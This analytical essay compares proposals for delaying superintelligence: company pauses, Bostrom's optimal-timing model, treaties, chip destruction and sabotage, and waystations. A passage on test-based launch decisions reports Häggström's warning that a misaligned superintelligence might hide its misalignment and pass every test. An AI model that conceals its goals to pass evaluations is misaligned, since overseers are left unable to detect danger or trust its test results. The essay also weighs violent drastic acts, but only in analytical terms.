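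Suppose researchers detect only half of a model's failures, and AIs could fix 95% of those. More than half of all failures would remain, almost all of them unknown, and the repaired model would look much safer than it was. Better detection methods would therefore help more than fixing even more of the known failures, but they are harder to develop because nobody has a complete list of failures to check them against.

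Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises a similar question about his own plan. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and they are certainly more informative than the models of 2023, but no one knows yet whether they are similar enough to a superintelligence for the lessons to carry over. If the important problems appear only at higher levels of ability, researchers would learn more from several shorter pauses as AI advanced than from spending the whole year or two on today's models.

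### Burning a lead

A company that is ahead in the race can slow down without waiting for an agreement. It can use some or all of its lead to work on safety and still not fall behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." This requires no inspectors and avoids much of the concentration of power that worries him about international enforcement.

A company's lead limits how long it can delay the frontier. If it is three months ahead but needs six months, its rivals can build the dangerous system during the last three. Planning to use a lead this way also gives a company a reason to race for one. If two equally good companies both race, they may arrive together with no lead to use, having lost time that both wanted for safety. Mowshowitz doubts that companies with a lead would often use all of it to delay.

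A company could also keep waiting after its rivals had overtaken it, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. The company could put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, but it would no longer control when anyone built the most dangerous systems. It would have to use its research to persuade the companies that had overtaken it.

Amodei's plan would use up the American lead over China. According to The Indian Express, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and make it harder for Chinese companies to steal American models or copy their abilities by training on their answers. If China were a year behind, American companies could slow down by a year before it caught up, which is half the longer delay he mentions. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger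 than Amodei does. Export controls might lengthen it, but they also make it harder to present the slowdown as a joint effort to avoid disaster.

### Why rivals might hold back together

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus among AI developers that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement not to race then needs strong enforcement, since each side would always gain by breaking it.

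Carlsmith's example of two countries, with extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10%, shows why AI may be different. Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.4, one neither dominates at 0.7, and extinction at 0. These values are invented for illustration and don't come from Carlsmith.

If the rival is going to rush, the country should rush too, because getting there first is worth 0.5 to it (0.5 × 1) and holding back is worth only 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4). If the rival is going to hold back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), so the country should hold back too and mutual restraint is stable.

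Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave. Similarly, if two governments each announce that the other will inevitably cheat, they can convince themselves to race even though neither wanted to. Carlsmith suggests that the incentives may be less hostile to a slowdown than people assume, but he does not claim that countries would slow down without enforcement.

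The result depends on what governments want and believe. Under Carlsmith's risk estimates, a country should keep to mutual restraint only if a shared future is worth more than about 56% of a future it leads. A government that found sharing the future with its rival almost intolerable would rush. So would one that put the risk from rushing at 20%, since rushing would then be worth 0.8. Carlsmith adds that a government with such beliefs may not even want an agreement.

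Restraint is also harder to sustain among several companies than between two countries. If a company has four rivals and thinks each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 66%. It may then rush, even though it would have waited if the others did. Regulation could remove this fear by binding all of them. Carlsmith is much more optimistic about regulation within one country than between countries, since governments already make airlines and drug companies prove that their products are safe.

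### A lower bar and a smaller gain

If Anthropic's six-week delay proves useless, the company can still start training in January, having lost some money and some of its lead. The delay won't have destroyed anyone's computers or brought down a government. An attack on the world's chip factories would do its damage whether or not the time it bought proved useful, and would probably provoke retaliation. Supporting a short pause can therefore be reasonable for people who are much less sure that it will work, or that superintelligence would otherwise be fatal, than they would need to be to support such an attack.

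Even a global pause needs to reduce the risk from AI only slightly to be worthwhile. At the 0.1% annual risk that Carlsmith assigns to other existential dangers, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.01 percentage points. A pause by one company has to be judged differently, because a more reckless rival might take the lead. That could make even a pause with few other drawbacks harmful, though this is unlikely if the company is using up a lead that it really has.

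The features that make these pauses easy to adopt also limit what they can do. A company that can resume whenever it likes may do so when competition is fiercest, which is probably when caution matters most. A pause by one company doesn't stop another, and a slowdown of a year or two ends whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

How much such a slowdown would help depends on how close researchers are to success. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they will finish in time without a slowdown, a 20% chance that they need up to two extra years, and a 40% chance that they need much longer. A well-used two-year slowdown would then raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%, a large gain for a fairly modest sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares would put nearly all the probability on the last case. If they are right, a year or two would make little difference unless governments used it to arrange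 a much longer halt.

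## Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing before full deployment

Waiting for a safer superintelligence also delays any good it could do. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs those deaths against the danger of launching too early, counting only people who are already alive. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

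Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient may reasonably accept the operation, or wait a while for a better surgeon.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person alive today will live another 40 years. With it, new medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97.1%.

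This threshold depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%.

The calculation also depends only on average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that the risk could mean the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this. The 97.1% figure shows how large the possible gain is, but it's a poor guide to how much risk people should take.

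### How long waiting pays

Alignment research should make a launch safer over time, so Bostrom next asks when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose research lowers the risk from p at a continuous rate k. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105.

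A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years of life to each person, so launching now is worth (1 − p)/m₁. For each year they wait, people gain and lose the following:

- They gain one year of ordinary life.
- They gain kp/m₁ expected years, because the risk falls by kp.
- They lose m₀(1 − p)/m₁ expected years, because a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as 1 + kp/m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − p)/m₁. Multiplying both sides by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives p > (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀). People should therefore wait until the risk p has fallen to this threshold, and then launch.

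At 10% progress a year, this threshold is 18.6%. The risk takes 8.1 months to fall that far from 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. Both figures match the waits that Bostrom reports. Other rates of progress give the following results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
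| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

Very slow progress shortens the wait because people would die in the meantime for almost no gain in safety. Very fast progress makes it worth holding out for a much lower risk, but the risk gets there quickly. The longest waits lie in between. From a 50% risk, the maximum is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year. Waits can be much longer if the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. (For a 95% risk and 1% progress, Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. The neighbouring entry is also 14.3, so this is probably a copying error.)

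The exact length of these waits has little effect on life expectancy. If the initial risk is 20%, waiting 8.1 months instead of launching immediately adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Waiting five years would lower the risk to 11.8% and reduce life expectancy by only about 2.4% compared with launching on the best date. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would have good reason to wait the five years.

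The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a delay of a few years would do them little harm. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years from a 20% risk, instead of 8.1 months, and about 20 years from a 50% risk, instead of 9.4 years. The true waits would be a little shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the wait from a 20% risk would still be about a decade.

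### How the answer changes with what people value

In one variation of his model, Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes benefits count for less the later they arrive. This generally lengthens the wait, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it changes his recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29.1 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, he again recommends launching immediately. Bostrom considers his basic result robust to such changes, and the waits stay modest in most of his cases, but this case shows that plausible assumptions about values can change the wait by decades.

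The best launch date also varies from person to person. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects another 60 years should wait nearly 13 years. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and those close to death can't wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore mean launching earlier.

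Bostrom considers one view that would lead to significantly longer waits, which is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill, lonely or in pain, which superintelligence might change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the young should risk theirs for a chance of living a thousand years.

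The largest change comes from caring about humanity's survival instead of the lives of people now alive. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, because new people are born, so the only harm in waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Let h be the yearly chance of that, and assume a successful launch would remove it. Each year of waiting then raises the chance of a good outcome by kp and lowers it by h(1 − p), so waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk p falls to h/(k + h).

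If h is 0.1%, the figure Carlsmith uses for other existential dangers, and the risk again falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.94%. Starting from 20%, the wait is about 29 years instead of 8.1 months. This is an illustration, not one of Bostrom's results, though he cites a similar 2021 model by Binder. Humanity's chance of surviving would be about 96% with the long wait and 81% with the short one. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years, and many of them might have lived for centuries if an early launch had succeeded.

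In 2003 Bostrom showed that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk, because so many people could live in the future. He doesn't retract that in his new paper, but he leaves the question of humanity's long-term survival for later work, which he admits "might never get done".

### Why a pause should come late

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. In a more realistic version, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. During Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to develop theories and study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins once AGI is technically ready to deploy and lasts as long as its developers hold it back.

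Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when safety research would speed up sharply. Researchers could study the actual system, run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use its own abilities to help them. They would fix the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow. In his numerical examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, then by 2% a year.

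In Bostrom's model, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut the risk by almost half. At the Phase 1 rate of 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. The calculation makes the case for a late pause clear, but Bostrom assumes these rates rather than deriving them from evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can't tell a real solution from a convincing false one, access to the finished system might bring no windfall.

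In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If an immediate launch would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause is 9.4 months. At 50% it is 1.3 years, and at 95%, five years. These results assume a 3% discount rate, some risk aversion, and a doubling of the quality of life if superintelligence succeeds.

In the 50% case, the risk that launching AGI kills everyone falls to 38.7% by the time AGI arrives and is still 20.2% after the 1.3-year pause. The model's optimal policy is to launch then, because research has become too slow to justify further deaths from old age. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and accepted the same rates of progress and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, would pause for about 66 years.

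The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI could make engineered pathogens easier to produce or help cause a major war, which would favour a shorter pause. An effective treatment for ageing would favour a longer one, since fewer people would die waiting. If the death rate before launch fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the 1.3-year pause would become 6.3 years. He thinks such a treatment is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. That likelihood matters because much of his case for hurrying assumes that nothing else will save the people now alive.

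### Launching when the tests look good

Bostrom also models developers who don't know the true risk and test the system as they improve it. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% chance of killing everyone fails four tests in five. The developers launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones, so the end of the pause depends on the test results.

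In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results justify an earlier launch.

The weak point is the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and he sees early signs of such awareness in current systems. If so, a very dangerous system could pass every test, and each pass would make its developers more confident. Even without deception, Bostrom's tests often can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

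### Is it worth speeding up to pause sooner?

The advice to be "swift to harbor" comes from a version of the model in which people can also shorten Phase 1. In the scenario with a 50% starting risk and AGI five years away, the best plan is to develop AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. People would get a successful superintelligence five years sooner, but the risk at launch would be 26.1% instead of 20.2%, because they would have skipped five years of research before AGI.

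Someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival would reject this trade. If the background risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, saving five years would avoid about half a percentage point of that risk but add about six points of risk from AI.

The plan is doubtful even for people now alive, because it relies on developers being able to stop once they have AGI. If they skip Phase 1 and competition then forces them to launch without a pause, the risk would be the full 50%, compared with 38.7% if they had spent the five years on research first. With Bostrom's death rates and rates of progress and no discounting, speeding up adds about 42 years to life expectancy if the pause happens and subtracts about 62 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a pause is above about 60%.

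That calculation uses the model's death rate of 2.5% a year. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, speeding up would lower life expectancy in this scenario even if the pause were certain. People who strongly prefer to have the benefits sooner might still choose to speed up. But the case for a late pause is much better than the case for hurrying towards it, and someone can accept the first without the second.

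Sixty per cent is also a lot to ask. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead. He thinks a clear enough danger might persuade the competitor that catches up to stop too. But he also says that nobody knows which company is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would probably last longer than the lead. The companies that paused in 2026 did so for weeks, with systems that were much less valuable than AGI would be.

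### How a pause could go wrong

Governments could make a pause last longer, but Bostrom thinks their involvement creates more ways for the pause to fail. An exemption for national security could move AI research from companies to the military, where developers might care more about destructive uses and the public would see less of their work. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger. An economic slump caused by the pause could increase conflict by making people see the world as a fight over limited resources. He also worries about secret projects, overhang and a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose.

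If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. They may also ignore the next warning if campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows. AI companies could respond to a campaign by playing down the risk and pushing safety researchers aside. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also lists possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research.

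Bostrom is particularly concerned that a short pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer. This could happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few decades will suit them, and by then a new group in the same position may have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent such an indefinite delay unless a single developer or an international body controls the date. A strong worldwide agreement would therefore best protect a pause from rivals, but it would also be the most likely to prolong the pause indefinitely.

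An agreement with a narrower aim could avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Both could then work on critical safety problems without either falling behind.

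### Who would consent to the operation?

Häggström, a mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, was shocked by the paper. He objects to its exclusive focus on people now alive, which he finds very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He calls the passage explaining this choice "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as the mere output of a calculation. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones, especially if policymakers might read it.

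Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can just choose a launch date and that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. Examining one moral view at a time is reasonable, but some sentences in the paper don't mention that their claims depend on that view. For example, the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is true only if the interests of people now alive settle the question.

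Another commenter there imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. The commenter argues that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet nothing is wrong with it under a theory that counts only the welfare of existing people. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, so his approach describes their behaviour better than one that weighs all possible future people equally. He may be right, but people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still want them to exist. Even a modest concern for that would favour a longer wait.

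Häggström also thinks the paper misjudges what living people want. If an average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he doubts they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He expects people to find the question absurd. Surveys could test this, though the answers would probably depend on whether people believed such long lives were possible. But if most people now alive would refuse the gamble, a policy that claims to serve them has to take that into account.

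Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but the developer of a superintelligence would be operating on everyone at once. Häggström accepts that requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests asking for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When a commenter complained that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. This reply defends the analysis but doesn't explain how humanity would make that decision.

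Delay raises a problem of consent too. An old person who would gladly accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure has no more say in a moratorium than a young person has in a launch. But a failed launch would be the worse imposition, because it would kill people who had refused the risk and leave nobody to reconsider. People who died during a delay would die of causes that were already going to kill them, and the survivors could still launch later.

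## When a temporary delay justifies a drastic act

A pause before deployment might last a year, and Goertzel's guardian would rule for two centuries, but either delay would be wasted if nothing important changed during it. How long a delay must be to justify a drastic act depends on how dangerous the act is, how fast safety work progresses during the delay, and what people face if that work fails.

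### The eight proposals side by side

| Proposal | How long the delay lasts | Who maintains it | Work that fills it | What ends it | What returns if the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI | It is meant to be permanent | The AI | None, since its goals must be right at launch | Nothing, unless its goals allow it to step down | Nothing, because an error in its goals is permanent |
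| AI guardian | 200 years, perhaps renewed | The guardian | Human research on safe superintelligence | A fixed date | A contest over the successor, or an unsafe successor |
| Faster or smarter researchers | Uploads add no delay; enhanced children need about 45 years | Nobody for uploads; governments for enhancement | Alignment research | A solution, or a rival's AI | The original race, with more capable people in it |
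| Destroying AI chips | Months, or perhaps 3 to 10 years if the factories go too | Whoever keeps destroying new chips | Mostly theoretical research | A rebuilt chip industry | A race with better algorithms and angrier governments |
| Sabotage of rival projects | A few years, its advocates hope | Rival governments | Talks on inspections and a joint project | An agreement, or sabotage that fails | A more secretive race |
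| Treaty | Possibly decades | The United States and China | Alignment research under supervision | A joint decision, or one side's withdrawal | A race with spare chips and stored-up ideas |
| Slowing the frontier | Weeks to two years | AI companies, perhaps with governments | Security, testing and alignment of current models | A company's own judgement, or the end of its lead | Much the same race, slightly later |
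| Pause before full deployment | Months to a few years | The leading developer, or governments | Tests and repairs on the finished system | Good test results, or a competitor catching up | A finished AGI and pressure to use it |

Most of these delays can end without anybody deciding that the world is ready, and the danger then returns however the research is going.

### How much delay is enough

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

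- Without the act, humanity has a 20% chance of success, meaning a win as Yudkowsky defines it.
- The act has a probability c of causing an irreversible catastrophe itself, for example by starting a war that ends civilisation.
- If it doesn't, each year of delay has a probability q of solving alignment.
- If alignment is solved by the end of the delay, the chance of success is 90%. Otherwise it returns to 20%.

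After T years, the chance that alignment is still unsolved is (1 − q)ᵀ, so the overall chance of success is (1 − c) × [0.9 − 0.7 × (1 − q)ᵀ].

Suppose an act carries a 10% risk and research has a 5% chance of success each year. The act immediately lowers humanity's chances from 20% to 18%. Research makes up this loss after about 7.5 months, and a ten-year delay raises humanity's chances to 43%. If the act's risk is 30%, humanity's chances first fall to 14%, and research takes about 2.5 years to make up the loss.

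The result is much more sensitive to the speed of the research:

| Yearly chance of solving alignment | Break-even, act with 10% risk | Success after ten years, 10% risk | Break-even, act with 30% risk | Success after ten years, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 18% | Never | 14% |
| 1% | 3.2 years | 24% | 13 years | 19% |
| 5% | 7.5 months | 43% | 2.5 years | 34% |
| 10% | 3.7 months | 59% | 1.2 years | 46% |

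If the yearly chance is zero, no delay is long enough, and people have run the risk of the act for nothing.

The yearly chance of success may also vary. In the 45-year enhancement plan, alignment researchers might make no real progress for the first thirty years and then have a 10% chance of success in each of the last fifteen. If imposing the halt carried a 10% risk, keeping it up for all 45 years would give a 68% chance of success. Ending it after thirty would give 18%, which is worse than never imposing it. Anyone proposing such a plan therefore needs good reason to think the halt will last through the final years.

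Short break-even times also hold only if useful research starts at once. If a violent act disrupted laboratories for two years, the break-even times in the table would be two years longer. A break-even time of 7.5 months would become more than two and a half years.

The case for acting also depends on the chance of success without the act. Even with unlimited time for research, an act with a 10% risk can't raise the chance of success above 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and one with a 30% risk can't raise it above 63%. Someone who puts the chance of success without an act at 85% should therefore reject both, however long the delay. This helps explain why people who are optimistic about AI find pivotal acts reckless and pessimists find them prudent, though they may agree on everything else in the model.

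A pause that everyone observes is much easier to justify. If the yearly chance of solving alignment were 5% and arranging the pause carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the pause would break even in about three weeks. A six-month delay would justify a risk of at most about 8%. But a pause by one company may not delay anyone else, and then the world would gain hardly any time.

The model leaves out some of the harms of delay. It excludes the deaths that dominate Bostrom's calculations, and it counts a war that kills millions as harmless if civilisation recovers. It also excludes other existential dangers, though at Carlsmith's 0.1% a year these would lower the ten-year figure of 43% by only about half a percentage point. A drastic act should therefore have to do considerably better than the model's break-even point.

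### A permanent ban or a twenty-year delay

In the model, a twenty-year delay can have a better chance of success than a ban without an end date. Suppose that imposing the ban carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the delay 10%. Governments would lift the ban only once alignment was solved, and there is a 20% chance that they never would. If a ban that is never lifted counts as failure, the ban has a 50% chance of success (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), compared with 58% for the delay.

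The temporary delay is the better choice because it is safer to impose. If the ban also carried only a 10% risk, its chance of success would be 65%. Whether permanence adds to the risk depends on the method. People might fight the creation of a permanent enforcement agency, but a treaty without an end date needs much the same inspectors as a twenty-year treaty, at least at first.

The comparison also depends on treating an endless ban as a failure. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines "victory" as avoiding a loss of control over AI and gaining the main benefits of superintelligence. A "costly non-failure" avoids the loss of control but gives up some of those benefits, and Carlsmith would accept it if necessary. A ban that is never lifted would be a costly non-failure if people went on living decent lives under it. In the model, the ban becomes the better choice if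 such a future is worth more than about 57% of a victory.

In his later essay on slowing AI, Carlsmith says that never building superintelligence would probably be a serious mistake. He also doubts that humanity could hold off forever, because he expects any real system of restraint to be too leaky to last. If he is right, a ban is a temporary delay of unknown length, and the model overestimates its value by assuming that it holds until alignment is solved.

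### What has to be true during the delay

A delay is useful only if researchers can work under the restrictions that create it. Destroying the chip industry is a poor way to buy time because it takes away the computers that many researchers need. Suppose the act carried a 30% risk and its only other effect was to halve the number of AI projects. Ten years of research with a 5% chance of success each year would then give a 34% chance of success overall. If losing the chips cut the yearly chance to 1%, the overall chance would be 19%, slightly worse than leaving the chips alone. A treaty does better because people keep their computers and existing models. Carlsmith points out that a halt meant to let AIs do alignment research must also provide enough computing power to run them and access to models capable of the work.

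People also have to be able to tell whether a solution is real. Fifty uploads could announce within days that they had solved alignment, but the supervisors outside would have no quick way to check. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that people find a real solution and a 5% chance that they accept a false one, and that whichever happens first ends the delay. If the act itself carries a 10% risk, the possibility of accepting a false solution lowers the chance of success from 43% to 39% with a ten-year limit, and from 81% to about 50% with no limit. A longer delay gives people more time to accept a false solution as well as to find a real one, so better ways of checking solutions may help more than extra decades.

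Somebody must have the authority to end or extend the delay, and must use it in response to evidence. Goertzel's guardian doesn't meet this condition, because nobody clearly has the power to change its end date. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China have this authority but must agree to use it. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if it results from a movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Officials who owed their positions to such a movement would find it hard to announce that the danger had passed.

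This authority also has to cover a delay that is failing. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith would let the safety standard for resuming development change if unapproved projects were catching up. For example, a secret project that nobody can find or stop might be two years from launch, with a 20% chance of a good outcome. If the coalition has a design with a 60% chance, waiting five years for one with a 90% chance would be a mistake. But a government that wanted to race could falsely claim that such a project existed, so the coalition would need some way to check.

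The people in charge also need to be able to wait. Mutual sabotage does little to help them wait, because both governments may keep working on superintelligence and fear that the other will soon succeed. Even after removing every rival, they may face internal time pressure, as Cederborg's examples show. If a faction cut a planned twenty-year delay to five years because it was losing votes, the chance of success in the model would drop from 58% to 32%. Such a calculation should use the delay people expect to get, which may be much shorter than the planned one.

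Finally, the delay must not leave the world less prepared than before. The attacks on Iran may have set back its nuclear programme by years, but inspectors lost access to the most important sites. Similar attacks on AI projects could leave governments with more hostile rivals and less knowledge of what those rivals were building. Overhang could do similar damage after a treaty collapsed. If such changes lowered the chance of success without an alignment solution from 20% to 10%, the break-even time would rise from 7.5 months to 3.2 years for an act with a 10% risk, and from 2.5 years to just over five for an act with a 30% risk.

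### Places to stop on the way

A delay can be useful even if researchers don't solve alignment before it ends. They may reach what Carlsmith calls a waystation, an intermediate goal that makes the rest of the problem easier.

His picture of the problem starts with two limits. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, which takes three things:

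- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control over an AI's motives.
- Risk evaluation establishes where the frontier and the edge of the range are, through tests and forecasts.
- Capability restraint keeps developers from moving past the edge.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave in which patches of slime release poison gas when anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch for spotting it, and they need the discipline to stand still until the way is clear. A pivotal act that only buys time makes everyone stand still. If nobody uses the lamp or finds a better torch during the pause, they will be in just as much danger when they start walking again.

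Two of Carlsmith's waystations are a global pause and a MAIM stalemate. Others include AIs that can safely do alignment research, enhanced human researchers, much better ways of seeing what happens inside an AI, and a coalition of countries that takes the danger seriously. A strategy can use several in sequence, as MIRI's does with a pause followed by human enhancement.

He says a good waystation should make clear why the path becomes much easier from there. This is a useful test for proposed delays, and a pause passes it only if people can name the next step and explain why they couldn't take it without a pause. Trustworthy AI researchers would pass more easily than a pause, because they could speed up almost all the later work. Tools for looking inside an AI would help people make it safer and recognise when they had succeeded.

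Working toward an intermediate goal can beat working on the final problem directly, even when time is short. In the model, a five-year delay with a 10% risk and steady progress of 5% a year gives a 32% chance of success. If researchers instead spend the first two years building safe AI assistants, making no other progress, and then have a 15% yearly chance of solving alignment, their chance of success rises to 42%. If the assistants take four years to build, it falls to 27%, because only one year remains to use them. Building the assistants first improves the chance of success if it takes less than about three years and five months.

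That calculation favours waystations that researchers can reach quickly. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy uploads are a long way off, partly because the work depends on slow biological experiments. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a huge increase in effort could speed this up, as could a narrow AI scientist built for the purpose. Even so, he expects capable automated alignment researchers to arrive sooner. They are the better goal for a delay of a few years, provided developers can make them safe. People who think developers can't do so would need a much longer delay to pursue uploads instead.

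Some waystations depend more on politics than on technology. AIs could help governments monitor chips or negotiate an agreement, which might make a pause easier to arrange. But Carlsmith notes that it isn't clear how much this would help if the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

### Time for alignment and time for institutions

The model so far includes only alignment research, but governments could also use a delay to prepare for superintelligence in other ways. Scher and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power. Carlsmith adds that people could use the time to strengthen the restraints, or to improve how society reasons and makes decisions before it chooses what to do next.

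A delay can justify a drastic act even without progress on alignment, if something else improves in the meantime. Suppose the yearly chance of solving alignment is zero, but governments use the delay to set up competent inspectors and a reliable way to stop reckless projects. If this raises the chance of success at the end of the delay from 20% to 30%, an act with a 10% risk gives an overall chance of 27%, and one with a 30% risk gives 21%. Both are improvements on 20%, but the second is too small to rely on.

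Institutions could also turn a short delay into a long one, as Bensinger hoped. In the model, a two-year delay with a 10% risk gives only a 24% chance of success. If there is a 30% chance that governments use those two years to arrange twenty more, at no extra risk, the chance of success rises to 35%, almost entirely because diplomacy gives researchers time to finish their work.

Alignment research and political work call for delays at different times. Alignment researchers may gain most from a late pause, when they have powerful AIs to study and use. Diplomats and legislators need to start earlier, because AI can't do much to speed up an election or make two governments trust each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. If an agency for AI took as long, a six-month pause after AGI arrives would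 be far too short to create one, although it might be very valuable to researchers.

Delays for alignment research and delays for building institutions also need different exit conditions. For alignment, the condition must be that a particular way of building superintelligence has been found safe enough. Institutional work has more visible milestones, such as a law taking effect or an inspection that both sides accept, and governments can set deadlines for them. But passing a law doesn't prove that anyone will obey it. A better condition would be that the institution has done its job at least once under pressure, for example by making a powerful country shut down a project it wanted to continue.

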